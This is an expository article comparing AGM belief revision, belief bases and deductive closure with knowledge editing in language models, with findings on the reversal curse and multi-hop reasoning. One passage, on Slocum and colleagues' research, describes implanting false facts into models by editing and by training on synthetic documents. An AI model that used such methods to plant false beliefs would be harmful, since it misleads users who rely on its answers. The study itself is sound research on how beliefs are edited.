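# Belief bases and deductively closed belief sets as models of what a language model knows

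## Belief sets, belief bases and edits to a language model

Belief revision is the study of how a believer should change their beliefs when new information arrives, especially when it contradicts what they already believe. It became a subject of its own in the mid-1980s, growing out of computer scientists' work on procedures for updating databases and philosophers' work on how scientific theories and judgements of probability should change. Most later work extends or disputes the theory that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, known by their initials as AGM. Since about 2021, researchers who work on language models (neural networks trained to predict text) have been developing ways to change single facts in a trained model, and some of them also call this belief revision.

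### Beliefs as sentences

In AGM, a belief is a sentence of a formal language with the usual connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (if … then) and ↔ (if and only if). A set of such sentences represents all of the believer's beliefs. This leaves out a lot, such as how strongly someone holds a belief, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), sentences are the best general-purpose representation available.

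*From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) illustrates the problem with an example adapted from Fermé and Hansson. Someone believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that John and Pedro are compatriots. They infer that Massaguassú is in Portugal, but then learn that it is in Brazil. They must give up at least one of their old beliefs, and logic alone does not settle which. The two men may not be compatriots, or one of the birthplaces may be wrong.

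To speak exactly about what follows from what, the theory uses a consequence operator, Cn. It takes any set A of sentences and returns Cn(A), the set of all sentences that follow logically from A. Three conditions define such an operator:

- Inclusion: A ⊆ Cn(A). Whatever is in the set follows from the set.
- Monotony: if A ⊆ B, then Cn(A) ⊆ Cn(B). Adding premises never destroys a conclusion.
- Iteration: Cn(A) = Cn(Cn(A)). Drawing consequences from the consequences yields nothing new.

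The theory also assumes that Cn includes classical propositional logic, so Cn(∅), the set of sentences that follow from no premises, contains the tautologies.

A belief set is a set K that contains all its own logical consequences, so that K = Cn(K). Anyone whose belief set contains "Shakespeare wrote Hamlet" therefore also believes "Shakespeare wrote Hamlet or Dickens wrote Hamlet", along with infinitely many other sentences. No person or language model believes all of these in the ordinary sense. The philosopher Isaac Levi answered that a belief set lists what someone is committed to believing, which is more than they actually believe. Most of the theory relies on this idealization because it makes the logic much simpler.

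### Three operations and six postulates

AGM treats a change of belief as a function: it takes a belief set and an input sentence and returns a new belief set. There are three such functions. Expansion adds a sentence p and removes nothing, and its definition is K+p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). Contraction, K÷p, removes p along with as much else as is needed to stop p from following from what remains. Revision, K∗p, adds p and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent. Expansion has a unique result, but contraction and revision involve a choice, so the theory constrains them with postulates. These are the six basic postulates for revision:

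| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K∗p = Cn(K∗p) | The result is again a belief set. |
| Success | p ∈ K∗p | The believer ends up believing the new sentence. |
| Inclusion | K∗p ⊆ K+p | Revision adds nothing beyond the new sentence and what follows from it together with the old beliefs. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K∗p = K+p | If the new sentence contradicts nothing, the believer simply adds it and keeps everything. |
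| Consistency | K∗p is consistent if p is consistent | A contradiction can remain only if the new sentence is itself contradictory. |
| Extensionality | If (p ↔ q) ∈ Cn(∅), then K∗p = K∗q | Logically equivalent inputs have the same effect. |

The postulates are norms. Camargo (2026) notes in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* that, on this view, a real case that breaks a postulate is an irrational revision, not an objection to the theory. Philosophers have still disputed the postulates, most of all Success, which requires accepting any new information. A sensible person might reject a claim that is too implausible.

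A second definition ties the operations together. To revise by p, first contract by its negation, then expand by p:

K∗p = (K÷¬p)+p

This is the Levi identity. It reduces the hard part of revision to contraction, the step where the believer decides what to give up.

The six postulates leave that decision almost entirely open. Suppose K is consistent and contains ¬p, so that the input p contradicts an old belief. Vacuity then does not apply. K+p is inconsistent, and because everything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, it contains every sentence of the language, so Inclusion rules nothing out. An operation that answered every such conflict by discarding all of K and keeping only Cn({p}) would satisfy all six postulates, though nobody recommends it. To do better, the believer needs a ranking of old beliefs or some other way to choose among them, which the basic postulates do not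 supply.

A belief base is a set A of sentences that the believer holds in their own right. It is usually finite and not closed under consequence. A sentence in Cn(A) but not in A is a derived belief, which the believer holds only because the base supports it.

*Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) proposes changes to documents claim by claim. It gives a practical reason for preferring bases, namely that a document does not contain every sentence its sentences entail. Sven Ove Hansson developed the theory of how bases change, which differs from AGM at several points.

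### What a knowledge edit is

A database also stores explicit sentences, or something close to them, and an administrator can look one up and replace it. A language model has no entry to look up, because training has spread whatever the model has absorbed over billions of numerical weights. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) contrasts structured knowledge bases, which people can query and update precisely, with language models, whose knowledge is implicit and whose answers vary with the wording of the question.

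Knowledge editing is the attempt to change one fact in a language model without retraining it. Researchers usually write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). An edit replaces the old object with a new one. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) first stated the task formally under that name in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*. They define a revision as an input x, the model's current answer y and an alternative answer a. The editor searches for new weights that make the model rank a above y for input x and leave its other answers unchanged. In their example, they edited a model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia so that it gave "Windhoek".

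Their editor is a neural network trained to predict which change to the weights will produce the new answer. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) used a related method that works on models with more than 10 billion weights. Ordinary training on the corrected example gives a gradient, a direction in which to shift the weights, and their small editing networks transform it into a more targeted shift.

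In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where a model stores a fact and to rewrite it there. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They then ran it again with noise added to the subject's name, which made the right answer less likely. Finally, they restored individual internal states to their values from the first run and measured how much each restoration raised the probability of the right answer. Over 1,000 factual statements, feed-forward modules in the middle layers had a decisive effect at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the subject's name.

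Their editing method, ROME, treats one of these modules as a lookup table in which a vector k, standing for the subject, retrieves a vector v, standing for what the model recalls about it. An edit takes three steps:

1. Compute k by averaging the module's activity at the end of the subject's name over a number of short texts.
2. Search for a v that makes the model output the new object, while its continuation of "Space Needle is a" stays close to what it was.
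3. Replace the module's weight matrix W with Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where C summarizes how other keys are distributed in a sample of Wikipedia text and Λ is proportional to v − Wk, the gap between what the module should retrieve and what it retrieves now. This makes Ŵk = v and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible.

The safeguard in the second step protects the model's representation of what kind of thing the Space Needle is. None of the three steps refers to what else would be true if the Space Needle were in Paris. If the edited model's answers about nearby landmarks or the local time zone also fit Paris, that is because the rest of the network happened to use the changed vector.

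Other editing methods leave the model's weights unchanged. SERAC, which Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, stores edits as text outside the model. For each question, a small classifier estimates the probability that each stored edit is relevant. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second small model answers using the question and that edit. Otherwise the original model answers without the edits.

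Researchers still divide editing methods into those that change a model's weights and those that keep a store, though the labels and the exact boundary vary. *DynEdit* (2026) contrasts parameter-modifying with context-augmentation methods, and *ManiEdit* (2026) contrasts model editing with memory-based methods. Much of the testing uses fairly small open models. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, tests ROME, several successors and some external stores on models with roughly 7 to 14 billion weights.

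### How editing came to be called belief revision

De Cao and colleagues wrote about knowledge, not belief, but they already wanted a model's output to reflect a "revised collection of facts". They asked for consistency, meaning that the model should also give the new answer to paraphrases of the question. Their scheme does not handle the wider consequences of a fact well. Informally, they allow an answer to change if one of the revised facts influences it, but their formal definition requires all other predictions to stay the same, and they check this on a sample of other questions. A model that correctly inferred a consequence of the edit would score worse if the sample included that consequence.

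In a 2021 paper, Mitchell and colleagues set three similar requirements. An edit should be reliable (the model gives the new answer), general (it also gives that answer to rephrased questions) and local (its answers to unrelated questions do not change). Their example of an unrelated question, after an edit about the British prime minister, is which team Messi plays for. Here too, nothing tests questions that are related to the edit but do not paraphrase it.

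Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) introduced entailment into the testing of model edits in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*. They also argued for using "belief" instead of "knowledge", because knowledge is traditionally viewed as justified true belief, and it is harder to show that a model knows something than that it believes it. They borrowed a deliberately thin notion of belief from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we may as well call a raccoon's informational state a belief, because the reasoning that predicts its behaviour is the same whatever we call that state. They then added two tests to the usual ones. After an edit to whether a viper is a vertebrate, the model's answer on whether a viper has a brain should also change, since the first fact is relevant to the second, but its answer on whether a viper is venomous should not. A year later, Mitchell and colleagues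 included logically entailed facts in an edit's proper scope, so that an edit making Boris Johnson prime minister should also make "Theresa May is the UK PM" false.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) made the connection to philosophy explicit in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, where they call model editing "essentially belief revision". They credit De Cao, Mitchell and Meng and their co-authors with the idea that a model should stay logically consistent as it takes in new facts. This is a little generous to De Cao's group, whose consistency was limited. The comparison persisted in later work such as *BeliefShift* (2026), which describes model editing and knowledge updating as the main setting in which people have studied how language models should take in new information.

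The requirement that an edited model give the new answer corresponds to the Success postulate of belief revision, and the requirement about paraphrases loosely resembles Extensionality. The requirement that other answers stay the same is harder to match to a postulate, because an edit normally replaces an answer the model already gives. The edit then contradicts an existing belief, and in that case the six postulates require almost none of the other beliefs to be kept.

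An edit also doesn't show which kind of change it represents. In 1991 Katsuno and Mendelzon distinguished revision, which is learning more about an unchanged world, from update, which is keeping up with a world that has changed. The Namibia edit is a revision because it corrects a mistake, while the edit about the prime minister is an update because it follows an event. Both are written as a triple with a new object. Among their twelve open problems, Hase and colleagues list a related one, that an edit comes without the source, evidence or conversation people use to work out what a new claim should change.

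### What "belief" means in this work

In most of these papers, a model believes something if it gives the corresponding answer to a suitable prompt. The answer is usually the model's most probable output. Hase and colleagues (2021) used a stricter test that also covered paraphrases and entailed statements. The models they tested had around 100 million weights and were consistent under paraphrase less than 70% of the time. They concluded that such models have belief-like qualities only to a limited extent. Those models are tiny by current standards, so the tests are now more useful than the figures.

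Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, use a stricter standard, which they call belief depth. They test whether an implanted fact affects tasks that depend on it only indirectly, whether it survives challenge and self-scrutiny, and whether the model represents it internally the way it represents facts learned in ordinary training. One of their false facts is that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. A model that believes this should use 450 when it writes code for a smart oven, and should raise its estimate of what a bakery spends on equipment maintenance. Working mostly with Llama 3.3 70B, they found that AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME, did poorly on all of these tests. Stating the fact in the prompt worked until someone challenged the fact. Further training on tens of thousands of synthetic documents that treated the fact as true often worked much better.

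Even then, whether a model appeared to believe a claim could depend on the question. One model trained to accept an inverse cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text, so on a thin reading of "belief" the model both believed and did not believe the law.

None of these tests settles whether a model has beliefs of its own. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) answer that question differently for different kinds of model. The operational sense of belief requires only answers that we can collect and compare before and after an edit.

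### Ana's job

Suppose a language model answers "Lyon" when asked where a woman named Ana works, and "France" when asked which country she lives in. Someone then edits the model, replacing the fact (Ana, works in, Lyon) with (Ana, works in, Turin). After the edit, the model answers "Turin" however the question about her job is worded.

It is unclear whether the model should still answer that Ana lives in France, because the edit contained nothing about where she lives. Turin is in Italy but not far from the French border, and some people work in one country and live in another. The old answer about France may have come from a text that gave her address, or only from her job in Lyon. The edit also doesn't indicate whether Ana has changed jobs or whether the model had her workplace wrong from the start.

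## Deductive closure and how far language models are from it

In AGM, a believer who holds that Ana works in Lyon, and that anyone who works in Lyon works in France, also holds that Ana works in France, even if they have never thought about it. The equation K = Cn(K) guarantees this and several other properties, and a real believer can have some of them while lacking others.

### What closure demands

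| Demand | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences of one belief | If p ∈ K and q ∈ Cn({p}), then q ∈ K | "Ana works in Lyon" brings with it "Ana works in Lyon or in Turin". |
| Joint consequences | If p, r ∈ K and q ∈ Cn({p, r}), then q ∈ K | "Ana works in Lyon" and "If Ana works in Lyon, she works in France" bring with them "Ana works in France". |
| Conjunctions | If p, q ∈ K, then p ∧ q ∈ K | Two separate beliefs about Ana and Marc bring with them one belief about both. |
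| Logical equivalents | If p ∈ K and (p ↔ q) ∈ Cn(∅), then q ∈ K | "Ana works in Lyon" brings with it "It is false that Ana does not work in Lyon". |
| Tautologies | Cn(∅) ⊆ K | Everyone believes "Ana works in Lyon or she does not". |

These demands overlap. Someone who believes every consequence of each individual belief also believes all its logical equivalents. If they have any beliefs at all, they also believe every tautology, because a tautology follows from any sentence. If they also believe all conjunctions of their beliefs, they believe the joint consequences of any finite number of them, since whatever follows from p and r together follows from p ∧ r.

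Closure under conjunction is the easiest of these to drop while keeping the rest. Suppose someone believes whatever they consider at least 90% likely. A consequence is never less probable than the sentence that implies it, so this person believes every consequence of each single belief. But if two independent claims are each 90% likely, their conjunction is only 81% likely, so the person doesn't believe it.

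In the standard model used by logicians who study knowledge, an agent knows a sentence if it is true in every possible world the agent has not ruled out. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, state two principles that this model makes valid: an agent who knows p and knows p → q also knows q, and an agent knows every valid sentence. Together they produce full deductive closure. If q follows from p, then p → q is valid, so the agent knows it, and an agent who also knows p therefore knows q. Without the second principle, an agent could apply every implication they knew and still miss q, because they might not know p → q.

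The combined result is called logical omniscience. Assuming it is a serious problem when an agent's computational limits matter. A logically omniscient attacker could factor any large number, but Halpern and Pucella point out that someone analysing a security system needs to reason about attackers who can't.

### Why the closed set is so large

A belief set is infinite because a single belief p implies p ∨ q, p ∨ r, ¬¬p, ¬¬¬¬p and so on without end. Many of these sentences have the same content, but the number that differ in content is still very large. A language with n atomic sentences distinguishes 2ⁿ possible worlds, and the content of a sentence is the set of worlds in which it is true. An atomic sentence p is true in half of them. Any consequence of p must be true in that half, and can be true or false in each of the other 2ⁿ⁻¹ worlds. So p has 2^(2ⁿ⁻¹) consequences that differ in content,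 which is 65,536 for five atomic sentences and more than 10¹⁵⁴ for ten.

Theorists accepted this because closure lets them ignore wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that each belief set corresponds to exactly one set of possible worlds, those in which all the beliefs are true. Two believers with the same set of worlds therefore have the same beliefs, however they word them and whichever sentences they started from. If new information p is compatible with the old beliefs, revision keeps the worlds in which p also holds. If it is not, revision moves to the p-worlds closest to the old ones, on some ordering of closeness. However, the model cannot describe someone who believes the premises but has not noticed the conclusion.

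### What a model affirms

To compare a language model M with this ideal, let B_n(M) be the set of sentences that M affirms when allowed at most n steps of written reasoning before it answers. This notation is specific to this reference. A model that answers "Lyon" when asked where Ana works affirms "Ana works in Lyon". B_0(M) contains the sentences M affirms without any written reasoning. A step can be a sentence or a token, as long as the choice stays fixed. The set also depends on the wording of the question and the method for choosing an answer from the model's output probabilities.

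In the older literature, the closest idea to B_n(M) is algorithmic knowledge, one of several logics for agents who are not logically omniscient. In Halpern and Pucella's version, an algorithm answers "Yes", "No" or "?" to each sentence, and the agent knows exactly the sentences that get a "Yes". What such an agent knows can be any finite set of sentences, so the definition does not require knowledge to be closed under any rule of inference. For B_n(M), the algorithm is M limited to n steps.

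No B_n(M) is deductively closed, because every closed set is infinite and a model can read only a limited number of tokens, so we can ask it about only finitely many sentences. The more interesting question is how far B_n(M) is from closure on short sentences that people might actually ask about.

### One fact in two directions

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found a failure that involves only one fact. They wrote sentences about invented people, such as one naming Uriah Hawthorne as the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, and trained existing models further on them. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases that all used the same order, either name first or description first. After training on facts with the description first, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, gave the right name for 96.7% of new prompts that contained the description. When given the name,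 it supplied the right description 0.1% of the time. For facts trained with the name first, the correct name was no more probable than a random name when the prompt contained the description.

"The Reversal Curse" also tested GPT-4 on real people. GPT-4 could name celebrities' parents 79% of the time, but given the parents' names, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, which would lower the second figure. But the Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, were also better at naming the parent than the child.

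If "A is B" expresses an identity, then "B is A" is logically equivalent to it, so the models fail on logical equivalents as well as on consequences of one belief. For other relations, swapping the two names may not be enough. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines a valid reversal by the inverse relation. "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother" entails that Cruise is her child, but it entails that he is her son only with the further premise that he is male. Propositional logic alone treats all of these sentences as unrelated. AGM can still cover them, because Cn has to include propositional logic but may include more, such as the logic of identity or the meanings of "mother" and "child".

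These tests also require the model to produce a name. A model that fails to do so might still answer yes when given the complete sentence, so some of the failure may be due to retrieval.

The same models easily reverse a fact when it appears in the prompt, so they can make the inference, but training on a fact does not make them carry it out. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argued that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens of training text because word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which a few items are very common and most are rare. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity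 Bridge*, changed the training data in a different way and raised the performance of a model with a billion weights on reversed questions from near zero to 50%.

Such remedies may not teach models to draw the inference. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on many facts in both directions, held back the reverse of some facts and then asked for it. Models trained on ordinary next-word prediction still scored near 0%. Models trained to fill in hidden words did much better, with one such method scoring 86.4% on a set of invented celebrities and another 45.0%. When the researchers never hid the name that came first in a fact, so that the model never had to predict it, accuracy fell to 0%.

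They then compared the models' internal states for a fact and for its reverse. These states were far apart, and a linear classifier could not distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to certain other facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store each direction separately. Their method could have missed a nonlinear link, and the language models they tested had only 340 million and 4 billion weights. If they are right, though, the reversed fact is not a derived belief in the sense used for belief bases, since the model affirms it but does not hold it because of the original.

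There is less evidence about equivalents in general. In 2021, Hase and colleagues tested paraphrases and also contrapositives, which turn "if p then q" into "if not q then not p". Their small models were inconsistent on entailments to varying degrees.

### Two facts together

Researchers have studied joint consequences much more, mostly through questions that chain facts together. "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" takes two hops, from the song to John Lennon (the bridge entity) and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. If we treat "the spouse of" and "the performer of" as functions, the answer follows by substituting equals for equals, so the two beliefs jointly imply a third.

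A model can answer a multi-hop question correctly without combining facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" because the phrase appears with her name in many texts, or simply because it is a good guess. They therefore removed questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training.

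Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by inventing 693 pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on the single facts. For 450 of the pairs they also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts, and they tested on the other 243. The models recalled the single facts. They did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out their reasoning, but scored at chance when they couldn't.

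One possible explanation is that a model processes its input layer by layer, so the first fact must be stored in an earlier layer than the second. But if facts were stored in random layers, about half the chains would still be in the right order, so layer order could not explain a score at chance. Balesni and colleagues also forced the facts into the right order, and it did not help.

The models could, however, combine two invented facts without written reasoning if both had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. They could also sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. After learning that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, a model could sometimes say who created that person's favourite language. In these tests Llama 3 8B knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without written reasoning, it answered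 about 20% of the two-hop questions, though it could have answered roughly 64% by combining everything it knew.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked for the mechanism in small eight-layer models that they trained from scratch on invented facts. All the facts appeared singly in training, and some also appeared in two-hop questions. The models learned to answer new two-hop questions when the second fact had been part of other two-hop questions in training, but stayed near chance when it had appeared only on its own, even though they had stored it. The lower layers found the bridge entity, which links the two facts. But when a model is trained on a single fact, its lower layers can find the answer and its upper layers only need to turn that into output, so the upper layers are never trained to look up a fact from an internal representation of its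 subject. Running the model's internal states through the same layers a second time removed most of the difficulty.

A model whose architecture lets it combine facts may stop doing so as training continues. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) built models of this looped type. Two of their three variants answered almost all of the new two-hop questions when trained to predict only the answer. When they were trained to predict every word, as language models normally are, their accuracy on these questions rose and then fell, although they could still recall both facts.

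*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* is more encouraging at first sight. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 500 invented people with 20 relations each, and tested it on new chains of two, three and four facts. It eventually answered essentially all of them without written reasoning, at a steep price in training questions:

| Chain length | Accuracy with the two-hop amount of training questions | Amount needed to pass 80% |
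|---|---|---|
| Two facts | 99.9% | 1× |
| Three facts | 2.5% | 10× |
| Four facts | 2.0% | 100× |

The number of layers needed also grew, in proportion to the length of the chain. The extra data was needed mainly because relations can be combined in so many ways, 20⁴ or 160,000 for each person in the four-fact case. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the original amount of data was enough. Starting with shorter chains before moving to longer ones also reduced the need for extra data but did not remove it.

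These results are more compatible than they seem. Yao and colleagues tested new combinations of facts, but they used so many training questions that almost every fact must have appeared in some other chain. Zhang and colleagues' models also succeeded under that condition. If a model has seen a fact only on its own, as when someone has just edited it into the model, it has had no training in combining that fact with others.

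Larger models trained on ordinary text are better at this, but still unreliable. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) took questions of two to four hops from the MQuAKE benchmark and selected the 2,508 for which Llama 3 8B answered all of the component single-hop questions correctly. The model got 1,294 (52%) of the full questions wrong. The error rate was 41% for two-hop questions and 59% for both three-hop and four-hop questions.

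Liu and colleagues also examined how the model reached its correct answers, by transplanting internal states into another prompt and reading what the model then wrote. If the model worked through a chain in order, the bridge entities should become readable in earlier layers than the final answer. On four-hop questions, the final answer often became readable first. They suggest that the model recalls many associated facts at once and then selects among them, which is not much like deriving a conclusion from premises.

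Some models struggle to combine facts even when the prompt supplies them, so that no recall is needed. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, on seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, and a question. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. Standard transformers were right about 50% of the time, and most of that advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first. Balesni and colleagues had found that Llama 3 8B could combine facts in its prompt, so size alone probably doesn't explain the failure.

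Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, compared immediate answers with written reasoning in models that were current in early 2026. Their 967 questions have four steps, at least one of them mathematical. One starts from the author of the play *Candida* (Bernard Shaw), moves to his country (Ireland), counts the three-member committees that seven people can form (35), and asks which Irish party dates from 35 years before 1968 (Fine Gael). With four options to choose from, the results were:

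| Model | Immediate answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.4% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 49.0% | 72.1% |

Some of these errors come from missing facts. But even when models answered every step correctly on its own, they got the whole question right only about 60% of the time on average when answering immediately, without written reasoning. Written reasoning added about 22 points in these cases, but it didn't help when a model got three of the steps wrong. It helps models combine facts they already know, rather than supplying missing ones.

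### Conjunctions and tautologies

Researchers have studied these two demands far less in unedited models. A model that answered yes to everything would affirm every conjunction and tautology, so a useful test would also have to check that the model rejects other sentences.

There is a theoretical reason to expect language models to fail to recognize some tautologies. Deciding whether an arbitrary propositional formula is a tautology is co-NP-complete, so no known method does it in a reasonable time for all long formulas. A transformer that answers at once has a fixed number of layers of computation, and Balesni and colleagues cite proofs that this confines it to a narrow class of problems. Unless some very widely held conjectures in computer science are false, no such model can distinguish all tautologies from all other formulas. It can still recognize simple tautologies such as "Ana works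 in Lyon or she does not", which are probably the only ones people need it to recognize.

### What written reasoning adds

When a model writes "The performer of *Imagine* is John Lennon", the bridge entity becomes part of its input. Balesni and colleagues suspect that written reasoning works so much better because a representation suited to producing "Lennon" as output may be poorly suited to looking up facts about him, and writing the name converts it into a representation that suits lookup. Each written step gives the model a new premise, so B_n(M) can contain many consequences that B_0(M) lacks.

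B_n(M) would still not be closed even if the model never made a mistake and could read texts of any length. Suppose that p and p → q each take n steps to establish, so both are in B_n(M). Deriving q from scratch may require both derivations and then one more step, which puts q in B_(2n+1)(M) but not necessarily in B_n(M). Closure at any fixed n would require the model to reach even distant conclusions within n steps.

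A real model makes mistakes, and its B_n(M) can lose members as n grows, because reasoning can overturn a first answer. If the model affirms p at once and then concludes after reasoning that p is false, p is in B_0(M) but not in B_n(M) for some larger n. Reasoning can correct wrong answers this way, but it can also overturn right ones. Longer chains also leave more room for error. In Gu and colleagues' tests, models answering directly had an error rate of 33.0% on the fourth step when they had to build on their own earlier answers, 4.7 points higher than when they built on the correct ones.

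*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) shows that the gains from more reasoning level off. On FRAMES, a set of multi-hop questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.8% with a budget of 100 reasoning tokens, 60.0% with 500, 70.0% with both 2,000 and 5,000, and 69.2% with 10,000. The drop at 10,000 is within the margin of error. The model also left much of the larger budgets unused, writing about 1,100 tokens when it had 2,000 and only about 1,200 when it had 10,000. These scores are totals, so they don't show whether the model answered the same questions correctly at each budget. Some sentences could enter B_n(M) while others leave it, even if the score stays flat.

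### Levi's defence of closure

Evidence that believers miss consequences of their beliefs can't refute Isaac Levi's account, because he takes a belief set to contain what someone is committed to believing, and nobody fulfills all of their commitments. On his account, GPT-4's failure to name a mother's famous son would be a lapse in performance, like a mistake in addition by someone who accepts the rules of arithmetic.

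This helps with language models only if they have commitments. We can test whether a person has commitments by pointing out a consequence of what they said. If you have said p, and I show you that p implies q, I can expect you to accept q or take back p, and to stick to that the next time we talk. A model can accept q or take back p within a conversation, as its success with facts in the prompt suggests. But unless something stores the correction or changes the weights, it is gone in the next conversation, and the model may well affirm p and miss q again. That looks more like a disposition to respond to argument than a commitment.

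The premises can also be inconsistent. If a model affirms p under one wording of a question and ¬p under another, B_0(M) contains both, so Cn(B_0(M)) is the entire language and the model would be committed to every sentence in it. Levi's reading has the same difficulty with people, who also contradict themselves, but a person can often say which of two conflicting statements they meant. With a model, someone has to decide which answers count before the closed set is useful.

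Even if models have no commitments of their own, people can use the closed set as a standard for judging them, as they already do in multi-hop tests. Liu and colleagues took the single facts that Llama 3 8B affirmed, derived some of their consequences and counted how many the model also affirmed. When a model affirms p and p → q but denies q, a tester can infer from closure that something has gone wrong, but not which of the three answers should change.

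Deductive closure is also far too demanding as a standard. It treats failing to name a woman's son the same as failing to affirm a disjunction that nobody will ever ask about. Closure doesn't specify which consequences matter or how much reasoning to allow, so testers have to choose both.

### Harman on clutter

In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman argued that closure is wrong even as an ideal, because a finite mind should not fill itself with trivialities. Most of what follows from our beliefs is of no interest, and working it out and remembering it would take time and space away from things that matter. Even in a language of only ten atomic sentences, a single belief can have more than 10¹⁵⁴ distinct consequences.

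Levi can reply that a commitment takes up no room in the mind. A person can be committed to affirming "Paris or Rome is the capital of France" if asked, without ever having thought of it. Harman's objection counts against actually drawing every consequence of one's beliefs, which Levi never required.

Harman also argued that logic describes what follows from what but does not tell anyone what to believe, and this argument is harder to deflect. Someone who notices that their beliefs imply q may have good reason to think q is absurd, and should then give up one of those beliefs. Levi could reply that the person is committed to either accepting q or revising their beliefs. That seems right to me as a description of how people argue, but it means that someone can be committed to q without ever coming to believe it.

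The burden of cluttering memory with consequences can be measured in language models. Yao and colleagues needed a hundred times as many training questions to get immediate answers to questions that chain four facts as to questions that chain two, and the models that Coda-Forno and colleagues studied seem to have needed a separate entry for each reversed fact. Deriving a consequence only when a question requires it takes a few hundred tokens and adds nothing to store. This favours Harman's policy of keeping the premises and working out the rest as needed. But a person can usually tell which consequences bear on their own plans, whereas a model answers other people's questions, which can't be predicted.

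## How a belief base is revised

Harman advised keeping the premises and working out the rest as needed to answer questions. Hansson's theory of belief bases, which he developed mainly in the 1990s, treats belief change similarly. The believer changes only a base A, usually a small set of sentences, and then believes whatever follows from the changed base.

### Independent standing

Most people believe "Shakespeare wrote Hamlet" in its own right, but they believe "Shakespeare wrote Hamlet or Dickens wrote Hamlet" only because it follows from that first belief. If they gave up the first belief, the disjunction would no longer follow from their belief base, and they would stop believing it without a separate decision.

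The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects most philosophers' view that bases express foundationalism, on which some beliefs are basic and support the rest, and that belief sets express coherentism, on which beliefs support one another. A closed set consists largely of sentences like "Paris or Rome is the capital of France", and coherentists hardly mean that such sentences help to justify anyone's other beliefs. The beliefs in a base can also support one another, as long as the person would not drop any of them just because they had given up some other belief.

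Ana's case shows why this matters, because the belief that she lives in France may or may not depend on the belief about her job. Let l stand for "Ana works in Lyon", t for "Ana works in Turin" and f for "Ana lives in France". Here are two bases:

- A = {l, l→f, ¬(l∧t)}
- B = {l, l→f, ¬(l∧t), f}

The one-workplace rule, ¬(l∧t), excludes Ana's working in both cities. In A, f is derived from l and l→f. In B, the believer also holds f independently, as someone who had seen Ana's address would. Since f already follows from A, adding it does not change the closure, so Cn(A) = Cn(B). AGM therefore represents both believers by the same belief set, K.

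### Remainders and selection functions

To revise by t, the believer first contracts by ¬t and then adds t, as in the Levi identity. With a base, the second step only puts the new sentence into the set, without closing the result:

A∗t = (A÷¬t) ∪ {t}

A base also allows the opposite order, adding t first and then removing the conflict. This order is useless on a closed set because every inconsistent closed set contains every sentence of the language.

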